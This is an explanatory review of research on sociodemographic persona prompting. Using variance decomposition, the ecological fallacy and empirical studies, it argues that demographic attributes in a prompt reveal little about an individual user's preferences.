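# Can language models infer individual preferences from demographic attributes alone? Persona prompting and its limits

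## The question and how a demographic prompt works

Persona prompting means describing a person in a large language model's input so that the output fits that person. The description can draw on values, hobbies, past conversations or anything else. When it lists attributes such as age, gender, education or employment, researchers call this sociodemographic prompting, or demographic prompting for short. Developers usually put the description in the system prompt, which contains instructions and context that the model receives before the conversation starts and the user normally does not see. Some do this to make a chatbot's replies suit the user. Others, many of them social scientists, want the model to answer a survey as the described person might.

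*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple demographic prompt alongside other ways of personalising a model. The study built on a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves and rated answers from chat models, and it brought back 530 of them two years later for the comparison. The prompt casts the model as a conversational assistant and asks for replies "tailoring your tone and content to the context and the user's preference". It then gives a line of data about the user and an instruction to keep the answer to around 50 words. In the paper's example, the line describes a retired man between 55 and 64 who has a vocational education, has never married and is a native English speaker.

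A model could infer a few things fairly directly from that line. The man probably does not need simplified English, and advice about impressing his boss would be of no use to him. But these are facts about his situation. The line contains nothing about what length, tone, or level of detail he prefers, or whether he wants a reply to take sides.

Kirk and colleagues had more information about him than the demographic line. He had written that people are stronger in unity and achieve more through teamwork. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise his statements and his past choices between answers. The resulting profile describes someone who picks concise, factual, well-structured replies, dislikes slang, and wants neutrality on contentious subjects. GPT-4o inferred this profile, so it may be wrong in places. Still, another retired bachelor with the same six attributes could easily like long,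 chatty answers full of opinions.

### What the attributes do to the output

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). It picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats. The model conditions its output on the text so far, which is called the context. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" reverses this.

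The demographic line works in the same way. "Retired" and "55-64" enter the context along with the instructions and the question, and they can shift the probability of every token in the reply. The direction of the shift depends on training. In the model's training text, words about retirement appear near some subjects, registers and opinions more often than near others. Developers then train chat models further on people's ratings of answers, which changes these associations. Anything the model adds for the retired man comes from the resulting associations, which may be accurate, outdated or caricatured. Researchers call it stereotyping when a model treats a person as a typical member of a group, often while exaggerating how the group differs from others.

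The line doesn't record any choice the man made. Given a description d and a question q, the model draws its reply from a distribution p(reply | d, q), so two men with the same d who type the same q get replies from the same distribution, however much their tastes differ. Any difference between their replies comes from random sampling. A demographic prompt can at most move the reply towards what suits people with those attributes in general. How much this helps depends on how much of the variation in preferences lies between such groups rather than within them, a share that statisticians call explained variance, or R².

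Real users ask different questions, and what they ask and how they word it also carry information about them. Kirk and colleagues point out that preferences partly track the kind of question people ask, so a model trained on many people's pooled choices can learn some of these preferences without any data about the user. Demographic attributes are therefore useful only if they add information that the conversation doesn't already provide.

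They also compared the demographic prompt with preference fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights using records of which of two answers people preferred. The comparison with the unpersonalised model is slightly confounded because that model's prompt lacks both the data line and the instruction to tailor. A difference between the two therefore can't be attributed to the attributes with certainty, since a model might change its manner merely because it was asked to tailor.

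### Describing the user or assigning a role

The PRISM-X prompt is a user description, which tells the model whom it is talking to. A role prompt instead tells the model to answer as that person. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, makes this distinction between role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and personalisation, where it belongs to the user.

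In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tested personalised assistants with participants and also had GPT-4o play each of those participants. The prompt gave GPT-4o the participant's demographics and written statement, and told it to rank the assistants as that participant would. In some runs, it also told GPT-4o to chat with the assistants as the participant would.

With a role prompt, the model guesses what the retired man would say, and a researcher can check the guess against what he did say. A user description instead produces a reply to the man, which is judged by whether he likes it. A model can predict someone's opinions correctly and still misjudge how he wants to be answered. For example, it might correctly guess where the retired man stands on a contentious issue and build its answer around that, but if his profile is right, he would have preferred a neutral answer. A model that plays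 a retired man badly might still explain his pension to him clearly.

The wording of a prompt does not always show whether the model is meant to play a person or reply to one. In *Whose Personae?*, a 2025 review of 63 persona studies, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues classify sentences such as "I am a woman. I have 2 kids" as role-play, but note that the first-person format simulates a user talking to the model. The model replies to the woman if the sentence is a user's message in a chat, but continues in her voice if the sentence opens a text that the model has to continue.

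Few researchers have directly compared telling a model who it is with telling it who it is talking to. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, asked open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters 2,410 factual questions, using 162 roles, mostly occupations. Prompts of the form "You are talking to a lawyer" produced significantly more correct answers than "You are a lawyer", but the difference was small, and no role reliably improved on a prompt without one. Because the questions were factual, the results are better evidence about accuracy than about inferring preferences.

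*GermanPartiesQA* (2024), which tested chat models on German party politics, found no sharp division between user descriptions and role prompts. Models gave much the same answers when a prompt opened with "I am" and a politician's name as when it opened with "You are" and the name. This may be because politicians' positions are on record, so a model that agrees with a politician will give similar answers to one that plays him. A retired man described by six attributes has no such record. Results from role prompts are therefore useful evidence of what a model associates with a group, but weaker evidence of whether answers based on a user description will please someone in that group.

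### From simulated respondents to personalised assistants

Demographic role prompts became a research tool through attempts to simulate survey respondents. In 2022 Argyle and colleagues wrote a first-person backstory for each real participant in three rounds of a large American election survey, and had GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, complete a sentence about how that person voted. They called the result a "silicon sample". The predicted vote matched the real one for 85 to 89 per cent of respondents, but the backstories included party and ideology as well as demographics. Among pure independents the match fell to between 53 and 62 per cent, not far above chance. Argyle and colleagues aimed to reproduce distributions of answers, and wrote that their approach does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) varied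 only surnames and titles such as Mr and Ms to create participants for replicas of classic experiments. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared model and human answers across 1,498 survey questions, 60 American demographic groups and nine models. They specified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biographical reply, or an instruction to pretend to be a member.

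Researchers also adopted persona prompting for personalisation, where the persona describes the user. The word "persona" was already familiar, because designers and marketers had invented fictional users since the 2000s to think about customers' needs. In Batzner and colleagues' review, personalisation was the main task in 44 per cent of studies. Gender, age, and race or ethnicity were the most common attributes, and only 35 per cent of the studies discussed whether their personas represented any real population. Commercial assistants now typically personalise by adding context about the user to the system prompt, often with the help of memory features, as Kirk and colleagues note. Researchers carried over the tests as well. Santurkar and colleagues had already named personalisation as a use for steering, and described the ability to represent the opinions of demographic groups as a key measure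 of it. That is a reasonable test of a simulated survey, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot can represent an individual user's preferences.

### Changed output, group match and individual fit

When someone reports that a demographic prompt "works", they may mean that the output changes, that it matches the group, or that it suits the individual. Each of these findings needs different evidence.

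A change in the model's answers is the easiest effect to show, because it requires no human participants. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health question put to Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. Without information about the user, the model answered yes. When the user's message stated a gender, it answered no, whether the user was female, male or non-binary. When given only a name, it answered yes for a typically male name and no for typically female or unisex names. When given earlier conversations from a user, it answered yes for every gender.

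Weeber and colleagues call the way a model receives an attribute a persona cue, and here the cue mattered as much as the attribute. The changes did not improve the answers. Doctors had checked that the correct answers to these medical questions do not depend on the user's demographics, so an answer that changes with gender must be wrong for some users.

To find out whether output matches a group, researchers need survey data. Santurkar and colleagues compare the model's spread of answers to a question with the spread among real members of the group. Their score for one question is

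alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of answer options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other by shifting probability along the scale. Take a question with four options from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in the group picks the first option and the model always picks the next one along, W is 1 and the score is about 0.67. If the model always picks the last option, W is 3 and the score is 0. Averaged over many questions, this is a measure of group-level alignment.

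On 500 contentious questions, using the best of the three prompt styles for each question, most of the models gave answers closer to those of the group named in the prompt. The gains were modest, and the models still matched some groups better than others. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the sizes of the gains are out of date, but the measure still helps show what a group-level result can and cannot establish.

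A model with a perfect alignment score can still be wrong about individuals. Suppose 60 per cent of a group would answer yes to a question and 40 per cent no. A model that answers yes 60 per cent of the time has an alignment of 1, but its answer agrees with a randomly chosen member's only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always answers yes predicts individuals better, agreeing with 60 per cent of members, but its alignment drops to 0.6. Santurkar and colleagues found something close to this always-yes pattern in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option.

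To test how well a model fits an individual, researchers need that person's own judgments. They can measure individual-level accuracy by comparing the model's prediction with what the person chose or said. This is the natural test for a role prompt, and it also works when a model predicts which of two replies a user will prefer. Researchers can also ask people to judge replies without revealing which system wrote each one. Kirk and colleagues did this, and their participants rated the models with personal information in the prompt below the model without it.

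## How much demographics can reveal about one person

At best, a demographic prompt produces answers that fit the average of a group. How much the group's members differ limits how well those answers fit any one of them. This limit applies to any predictor given only demographic attributes, whether a chat model, a regression or a person.

### Differences between groups and within them

Take a preference that varies along a scale, such as how long someone likes a chatbot's answers to be. Call it Y, and let D stand for a person's complete set of attributes: male, 55 to 64, retired, never married and so on. Everyone with the same D forms a group, and the group has an average preference, written E[Y | D]. The variance of Y, which is the average squared distance from the overall average, splits into two parts:

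Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | D]) + E[Var(Y | D)]

The term Var(E[Y | D]) measures how far the group averages lie from the overall average. E[Var(Y | D)] measures how far individuals lie from the average of their own group. R² is the between-group share of the total:

R² = Var(E[Y | D]) / Var(Y)

An R² of 0 means every group has the same average, so knowing someone's group doesn't improve a guess about what they want. An R² of 1 means all members of a group want the same thing.

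A predictor given only D minimizes its mean squared error by guessing the group average. The remaining error is the variance within groups, (1 − R²)Var(Y). A better model can estimate the group averages more accurately, but it can't reduce the error below this minimum, because it has to make the same prediction for everyone with the same D. Only further information about the person, such as something they wrote or chose, can lower the minimum.

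### What an R² of 0.10 is worth

Suppose preferred answer length is scored from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and demographics explain a tenth of the variance. The total variance is 400, of which 40 is between groups and 360 is within them. The standard deviation is therefore about 6 points for the group averages and about 19 points for people within a typical group.

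Suppose the retired man's group averages 56, one standard deviation above the overall average. The best guess for him is then 56. But if preferences follow a normal distribution, about a third of his group score below 37 or above 75, and 37 per cent prefer shorter answers than the average person does.

The correlation between the best prediction and the truth is the square root of R², here about 0.32. The typical error, meaning the root of the mean squared error, shrinks by a factor of √(1 − R²), from 20 points to 19. One can also ask how often the prediction puts a person on the correct side of the average. For two normal variables with correlation r, the answer is

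1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which comes to 60 per cent, against 50 for a coin toss. Other values of R² give the following:

| R² | Correlation with the truth | Reduction in typical error | Correct side of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.17 | 1.5% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 16% | 68% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 29% | 75% |
| 0.72 | 0.85 | 47% | 82% |

To be right nine times out of ten, a predictor would need an R² of about 0.90.

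An advertiser with millions of customers can make money from a 60 per cent hit rate, because it only needs to be right on balance. When a chatbot adjusts its answers with the same hit rate, four users in ten get an answer further from what they want, and they don't benefit from the improvement for the other six. They lose little if the adjustment is as small as the true group difference, but more if it is larger.

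### The cost of exaggeration

Let m be the true average of a person's group and μ the overall average. Suppose a model has the direction of every group difference right but multiplies its size by k, so that it predicts μ + k(m − μ). Its error for a person with preference Y is

(Y − m) − (k − 1)(m − μ)

The part Y − m is the person's distance from the group average, and it averages out to zero within each group. It is therefore uncorrelated with the other part, and the mean squared error is the sum of the two variances. In units of the total variance:

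error = 1 − R² + (k − 1)²R²

A model that ignores demographics and always predicts the overall average has k = 0 and an error of 1. A model with accurate group differences has k = 1 and an error of 1 − R². At k = 2 the error is 1 again, and above that the model predicts individuals worse than if it ignored demographics. This break-even point is the same for every R² above 0, because R² scales gains and losses in accuracy equally.

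With an R² of 0.10, a model that triples the group differences has an error of 1.3. In the example, it predicts 69 for the retired man instead of 56, and its typical error across all users is about 23 points, compared with 20 for no personalisation. A model that has the direction backwards (k = −1) does equally badly. Mild exaggeration does less harm, since three quarters of the benefit remains at k = 1.5. Halving the true differences also preserves three quarters of the benefit, and understating them is never worse than ignoring them. Small adjustments are therefore safer when a developer doubts that a model estimates the size of group differences correctly, particularly since language models have often exaggerated them.

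Some common measures of accuracy cannot detect this problem. Multiplying the differences by 3 changes neither the correlation between prediction and truth nor the share of people on the correct side of the average. A study that reports only correlations could therefore give the same score to an accurate model and one that exaggerates the differences. The formula also assumes that the model's only mistake is one of scale, so it understates the total error if the model is also wrong about particular groups.

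### The ecological fallacy

Data about groups can make demographics look far more informative about individuals than they are. The sociologist Robinson showed this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using figures from the 1930 American census. The percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents had a correlation of 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine regions and 0.773 across states. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203, so race explained about 4 per cent of the variance in literacy.

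By Robinson's counts, about 16 per cent of Black people aged ten and over were illiterate, against just under 3 per cent of white people. He linked the difference to lower educational standards for Black Americans. Even so, anyone who guessed that a Black person was illiterate on the basis of race would have been wrong about 84 per cent of the time.

Regional and individual correlations can have opposite signs. Immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (a correlation of 0.118), but regions with more immigrants had lower illiteracy (−0.619). This could happen if immigrants settled mainly where most of the locals could read. Robinson explained that the regional correlation depends only on each region's totals, such as its numbers of immigrants and illiterate people. Many different combinations of individuals fit the same totals.

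Researchers now call the general mistake of treating a group's behaviour as that of its members the "ecological fallacy". It matters for demographic prompting because averaging cancels out individual differences. If R² is again 0.10 and a model correctly predicts every group's true average, its predictions will have a correlation of about 0.96 with the observed averages of groups of 100 people. For the individuals in those groups, the correlation will be only 0.32. High group-level alignment is therefore to be expected even from a model that predicts individuals poorly.

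Annotators label texts used to train or test language software. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tried to predict how 5,002 American annotators had labelled online comments as toxic or not. The baseline was a small language model, RoBERTa, with a separate output layer for each annotator. The study then added layers shared by all annotators of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation, testing one attribute at a time. As a control, it shuffled people between groups at random.

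The group layers produced no significant improvement over the baseline or the random groups. For women, the accuracy score (macro F1, out of 100) was 62.2 without gender groups, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with random ones. But the baseline had already learned from an average of about 22 labels by each person, so the experiment shows only that demographics add little to a record of someone's behaviour. They may still be useful without such a record, and Orlikowski and colleagues note that group attributes can serve as base rates for individual decisions.

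### How much demographics explain in practice

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured the explained share directly. They collected ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts and had also given information about themselves. The raters had judged whether tweets were toxic, emails polite, replies ironic or everyday actions acceptable, among other things. Most were American crowdworkers. For each dataset Hu and Collier fitted a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

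rating = effects of the rater's attributes + baseline of the text + remainder

The baseline accounts for some texts seeming worse than others to everyone, so an obviously vile tweet does not count as disagreement between people. The marginal R² is the share of variance that the attributes explain.

The values ranged from 0.005 to 0.106, with a median of about 0.03. Only one dataset, on toxicity, exceeded 0.10, and its attributes included which kinds of website people used and how serious a problem they thought toxic posts were. The value for politeness was 0.014. Two datasets with volunteers from 87 countries had values of 0.005 and 0.017. An international sample therefore did not by itself make demographics more informative, although these datasets also recorded little about the volunteers.

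These figures somewhat understate how much attributes reveal about differences between people, because the total variance includes differences between texts, which no attribute of a rater could explain. Excluding those differences, using the paper's numbers, raises the shares to between 1 and 15 per cent. Even explaining 15 per cent of the variance reduces the typical error by only about 8 per cent. Some of the unexplained variance is noise that better information about people would not remove, because the same person does not always rate the same text the same way.

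Hu and Collier then tested whether language models could use the attributes. Six models predicted 600 ratings from each of four datasets, once with the rater's description in the prompt and once without. The models dated from 2023 and included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and 70-billion-parameter versions of the open-weight Llama 2 and Tulu 2. Averaged across the models, the description improved at least one measure of accuracy in every dataset, but the gains were mostly small and inconsistent. With the description, GPT-4, the strongest model overall, improved only on the irony dataset. On the other three, its predictions explained slightly less of the variance in people's ratings.

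Some of the improvement probably did not come from telling people apart. On the toxicity dataset where attributes mattered most, the average error fell by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but neither the explained variance nor the agreement beyond chance rose. The longer prompt could have produced this result by making the models harsher or milder in general, which would have moved them closer to the average human rating. On another toxicity dataset, the description raised the basic Llama 2 model's explained variance from 0.17 to 0.40. The attributes accounted for only about 0.03 of the variance in that sample, so they can hardly explain the whole gain. Hu and Collier describe the Llama 2 models as arguably too sensitive to the descriptions.

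The descriptions helped most with texts on which raters often disagreed with each other, but only by about a point. For example, a model could move its guess from 3 to 4 for a particular rater. It did less well when ratings spanned the whole scale, where knowing the individual would matter most.

Hu and Collier used the 2012 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, to see what happens when attributes are more informative. They chose 21 questions and paired each with two sets of attributes. For each of the 42 combinations, they fitted a linear regression to the real answers of 600 respondents and compared its R² with the R² that models achieved from a prompt alone. The models' R² rose with the regression's, and where the regression explained less than a tenth of the variance, the models often explained almost none.

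In this comparison, one version of Tulu 2 captured 81 per cent of the regression's R², the study's best-known figure. If the regression explained half of the variance in answers to a question, the model would explain roughly 40 per cent of it. The figure is not the share of answers the model got right, or the share of the differences between people that it explained, although a sentence in the paper's introduction suggests the latter. It is still a good result for a model that had seen none of the respondents' answers. On the presidential vote, the same model reached an R² of 0.36, against 0.50 for the regression, and its result ranged only from 0.31 to 0.38 when the order or wording of the attributes changed.

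A newer model might well capture more than 81 per cent, but that would make little difference for most of the rating tasks, because the regression itself explained so little of the variation in ratings.

### Preferences for chatbot answers

Liking a chatbot's reply is different from judging whether a tweet is toxic. The closest evidence on replies comes from the 2023 dataset that PRISM-X later built on. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score of up to 100.

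The topics people chose varied somewhat with their demographics. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and participants over 55 asked more about elections and travel, and less about finding a job, than the youngest group did. Kirk and colleagues tested demographic effects across 22 topics and found that 11.4 per cent were significant at the 99 per cent level, far more than chance would produce. But the effects were small. Participants had been asked to make some conversations about their values and others about something controversial, and even combined with these instructions, demographics explained on average only 3 per cent of the variance in whether someone chose a given topic, and at most 11 per cent.

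People's scores for the answers seem to have depended even less on demographics. Kirk and colleagues call the differences in scores between groups "very minor". The ranking of models did change with the group. For example, one small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa. But small differences in score can reorder models in the middle of a ranking, and rankings from samples of 100 people were noisy. Two groups could also give similar average scores while liking different answers.

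A more direct sign of individual variation comes from 40 cases in which different participants happened to rate the same answer to the same message. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35.4 points. Eight people who typed "hello" and received "Hello! How can I assist you today?" gave scores from 21 to 100. In 44 cases where one participant rated two or more identical answers, the gap averaged only 5.8 points.

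So most of the disagreement was not slider noise. But the cases are few, many are greetings, and participants who saw identical answers side by side could easily rate them consistently. Some people may also rate everything more generously than others, which Kirk and colleagues say they cannot separate from real differences in taste. These cases also don't show how much of the gap demographics would explain.

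### Could combinations of attributes reveal more?

Hu and Collier rightly call their linear regression a "weak baseline". It adds up the separate effects of age, gender and education, so it misses cases where one attribute changes the effect of another, which social scientists discuss as intersectionality. For example, among graduates, men might be more likely than women to hold a certain preference, but among people who left school early, they might be less likely to hold it. A regression without interactions could then find no effect of gender.

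The limit set out at the start of this section already allows for non-linear effects. It treats each complete combination of attributes as a separate group and lets the group averages differ in any way, so no non-linear method can beat it. However, a linear regression may underestimate the true R², so the real ceiling for those tasks could be higher than the 3 per cent median.

How much higher is hard to measure, because few people share each combination of attributes. Kirk and colleagues note that the expected number of Black women aged 18 to 24 in a census-matched sample of 300 is 0.83. With so few people per combination, a flexible model can fit the individuals in its data and appear to have found a pattern, so it should be tested on people outside that data. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with raters' age, gender, race and education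 together. It predicted new raters' ratings hardly any better than a model given only the text. A network of that size can represent interactions between attributes, so the result is evidence against large gains from those interactions, at least for the study's five rating tasks and those four attributes.

The type of question makes a bigger difference. Attributes predict better when a question concerns the group itself. Orlikowski and colleagues, for example, cite evidence that LGBTQ people tend to find homophobic content more toxic than other people do. Attributes predict best when people are divided along political lines. Hu and Collier's regression, with its full set of attributes, explained 72 per cent of the variance in the 2012 presidential vote. Among the 21 survey questions, it explained 66 per cent for approval of the president's handling of the economy, but only 24 per cent for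 whether gay couples should be allowed to adopt and 22 per cent for immigration checks. Hu and Collier suggest that growing polarisation has made American votes easier to predict.

Even here, demographics do not explain all of the accuracy. The description of each voter also covered attitudes and behaviour, and a person's other political opinions are a good guide to their vote. Argyle and colleagues' results for pure independents are consistent with this. GPT-3 was given their demographics too, but its predictions of their votes were not much better than chance.

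## Tests of predicting people's judgments from demographic prompts

The variance that demographics explain limits how accurate any prediction from them can be, but language models may fall well short of that limit. To test this, researchers take people whose judgments are already recorded, describe them to a model in a role prompt, and compare the model's answers with theirs. The models in the tests below had no special training for the task.

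Raw accuracy means little in such a test. Most people agree that a friendly email is polite, so a model can often predict a rating without knowing who gave it. Researchers therefore compare the model's accuracy with and without the person's attributes. As a stricter control, they give the model another person's attributes. If those improve its predictions just as much, the improvement doesn't come from information about the person.

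### Predicting individual ratings

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) carried out the largest early study of this kind in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*. They gave 17 models texts from seven datasets that people had labelled for toxicity, hate speech, sentiment or the writer's stance on an issue. The prompt listed a rater's gender, race, age, education and political affiliation and asked how that person would label the text.

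The profiles changed many answers, including, in one extreme case, more than 80 per cent of a small model's labels for a dataset. But no change was consistent across all the models, and the models whose answers changed most did not gain more accuracy.

Only two of the seven datasets came with the raters' real attributes. On these, Beck and colleagues could check predictions against individuals, who had used five-point scales. The two best models overall, InstructGPT from OpenAI and OPT-IML from Meta, matched the individual's rating this often:

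| Model | Toxicity, no profile | Toxicity, with profile | Sentiment, no profile | Sentiment, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) | 43% | 44% | 34% | 37% |
| OPT-IML (30 billion parameters) | 42% | 45% | 28% | 32% |

Random guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time. The profiles raised accuracy by one to four percentage points, but the models still got more than half of the ratings wrong. Hu and Collier's tests with GPT-4 and other models had similar results.

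For the other five datasets, Beck and colleagues used profiles from the toxicity raters. They prompted each model with five profiles per text and took the most common answer as its prediction. This raised InstructGPT's accuracy on a second toxicity dataset from 76 to 79 per cent, and OPT-IML's from 58 to 64. The people described had never rated those comments, so the gains can't have come from information about the raters. Taking a majority vote over five prompts may have cancelled out some errors, or the extra text may have changed how readily the models called a comment toxic. On the two stance datasets, the profiles lowered accuracy by one to five points.

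### Guessing which answer someone prefers

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, studied a question closer to what a chatbot needs to know. Developers often use a language model instead of human evaluators to judge which of two answers is better. Dong and colleagues tested a personalised judge, which reads a description of a user and picks the answer that user would prefer. Kirk and colleagues later used GPT-4o in a similar way to stand in for their participants.

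The description given to a personalised judge often contains little or nothing relevant to the question, a problem Dong and colleagues call persona sparsity. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor gives little idea of what they like to drink. Even a long description can be sparse in this sense, and a description that is informative for one question can be useless for another.

They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Cohere's Command R+ on several tasks with two options each, where guessing would be right half the time. For three of the tasks, they also report accuracy without the description:

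| What the model had to pick | With description | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answer that a participant in the 2023 PRISM dataset rated higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| The answer that a respondent gave to an American opinion survey | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| The essay that a person wrote in response to a sad news story | 59.1% | 49.8% |

Dong and colleagues attribute these figures to Command R+, but those in the first column are the ones they report elsewhere for GPT-4. If the columns come from different models, the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the description.

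In two of the tasks, the descriptions also went beyond basic demographics, including party and ideology for the survey respondents and personality scores for the essay writers. On a fourth task, built from Reddit posts, GPT-4 reached 95 per cent, but one of the two answers often directly reflected a stated attribute. Dong and colleagues say this may not be personalisation at all.

The PRISM result is the most relevant to chatbots. If the two columns are comparable, the judge had about four fifths of its advantage over guessing even without a description of the user. One answer was often better than the other, and Dong and colleagues note that the preferred choice was then evident whoever the user was. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) later used PRISM to test preference prediction too. Five models got between 49 and 71 per cent right with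 no profile, and the study's own profiles, based on people's behaviour, performed about the same as the baselines or worse.

Dong and colleagues also asked the judges to rate their certainty from 1 to 100, so that a judge could flag a sparse description, and counted ratings above 80 as high certainty. GPT-4 gave a high certainty rating in 120 of 991 PRISM cases and got 90 per cent of them right, compared with 70 per cent of the rest. For the survey answers, it gave a high rating in 480 of 3,015 cases and got 80 per cent of them right, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. GPT-3.5 did equally badly on the survey whether or not its certainty rating was high.

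High certainty doesn't prove that the description helped. When Dong and colleagues cut the PRISM descriptions down to religion alone, GPT-4 was still highly certain in 92 cases and right in 88 per cent of them, presumably because it recognised pairs in which one answer was clearly better. On the survey, certainty did depend on the description, since GPT-4 was highly certain in only 10 cases when given religion alone. In both tests, filtering by certainty selects the easier cases but doesn't make the hard ones easier to predict. A chatbot can't discard uncertain cases as an evaluator can, so at best it could give most users an unpersonalised answer.

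People given the same information did about as well as GPT-4. Dong and colleagues showed 300 of the survey cases to 30 Americans recruited online and asked them to guess each respondent's answer from the description. The majority of three guesses per case was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 62.3 per cent for GPT-4 and 59.6 per cent for single human guesses. On cases rated as highly certain, GPT-4 got 38 of 48 right and the human majority 30 of 42, which is too few to say which was better. The similar scores suggest that the limits of the descriptions caused much of the error, but people can also misjudge group averages, so their score is not an upper limit on accuracy.

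### Whom a demographic prompt helps

The average gain can be near zero even when predictions improve for some groups and worsen for others. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, tested for this using POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 ratings from a demographically representative American sample. They had nine models rate Reddit comments for offensiveness and emails for politeness, and measured how far each rating was from the average given by men, women, or Asian, Black or white raters. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a later version of the study added small open-weight models from 2024.

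When the prompt named no identity, the models' ratings were closer to those of white raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Sun and colleagues then named a group in the question, for example "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" This improved GPT-3.5's predictions of how offensive Black raters found a comment, but made no difference to GPT-4's. It made both models worse at predicting Black raters' politeness ratings. Some models, including GPT-3.5, often declined to rate a text when the prompt named a group such as Black people, which complicates the comparison.

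Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, repeated the test on a larger scale, using 43,402 ratings of politeness, offensiveness and intimacy by 971 people. They tested 23 versions of open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. Each model rated each text without a profile, with one attribute (gender, age, race or education), and with two attributes, such as "Black" and "woman". Occhipinti and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the distribution of real ratings in the group, using the same alignment score as Santurkar and colleagues, where 1 is a perfect match. On a five-point scale, a drop of 0.01 in the score is equivalent to moving 4 per cent of the probability one step further from the group's ratings.

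Eleven of the 23 models were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other twelve were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions, as chat assistants are. Profiles improved alignment for ten of the base models. Among the instruction-tuned models, profiles improved alignment for five, reduced it for five and left it unchanged for two.

Demographic profiles moved the instruction-tuned models' judgments closer to those of white people, men, and people with a high-school or college education, but further from those of Black people, Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest drops in alignment were on offensiveness, where naming the group lowered it by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 each for Asian raters and women, and 0.087 for Black women. The last figure is equivalent to shifting about a third of the probability one step in the wrong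 direction. On politeness, the profiles did not lower alignment for any of these minority groups.

These scores rest on an average of six ratings per text, so a small group's "spread" may reflect only one or two raters. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons against references with matched numbers of raters and against a measure that ignores spread. In these checks, the instruction-tuned models still leaned towards white raters by default, though the gaps were smaller.

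They also compared how much a group's offensiveness ratings really differed from the overall average with how much the profile moved the instruction-tuned models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

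Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average person did, but the models predicted that women would find them more offensive. For Black raters, the models predicted the direction of the difference correctly but overstated its size by about half. By the previous section's arithmetic, that overstatement alone would still leave a gain. Alignment fell, which suggests the models also made another error, such as starting from ratings that were already too high or shifting ratings on the wrong comments.

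Occhipinti and colleagues favour the first explanation. Across models and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness rating, the more alignment fell (a correlation of −0.93). For politeness, profiles that raised ratings usually improved alignment, because the models rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58). The Asian profile also raised politeness ratings, although Asian raters had given lower ratings than average. A profile can therefore improve group-level alignment while getting the direction of the group's difference from other people wrong.

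The same reasoning makes the base models' gains less impressive, because these models overestimated offensiveness without profiles, and the profiles tended to lower their ratings. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but model size had almost no correlation with how much a profile helped.

### Guessing the group from the behaviour

Asking a model to act as a member of a group tests several abilities at once, since the model has to know about the group and also produce suitable output. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2025), in *To Generate or Discriminate?*, turned the task round. In inverse sociodemographic prompting, the model sees what someone did and guesses which group they belong to. The two directions are linked by Bayes' rule:

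P(group | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | group) × P(group)

If members of different groups behave in nearly the same way, neither direction can work well.

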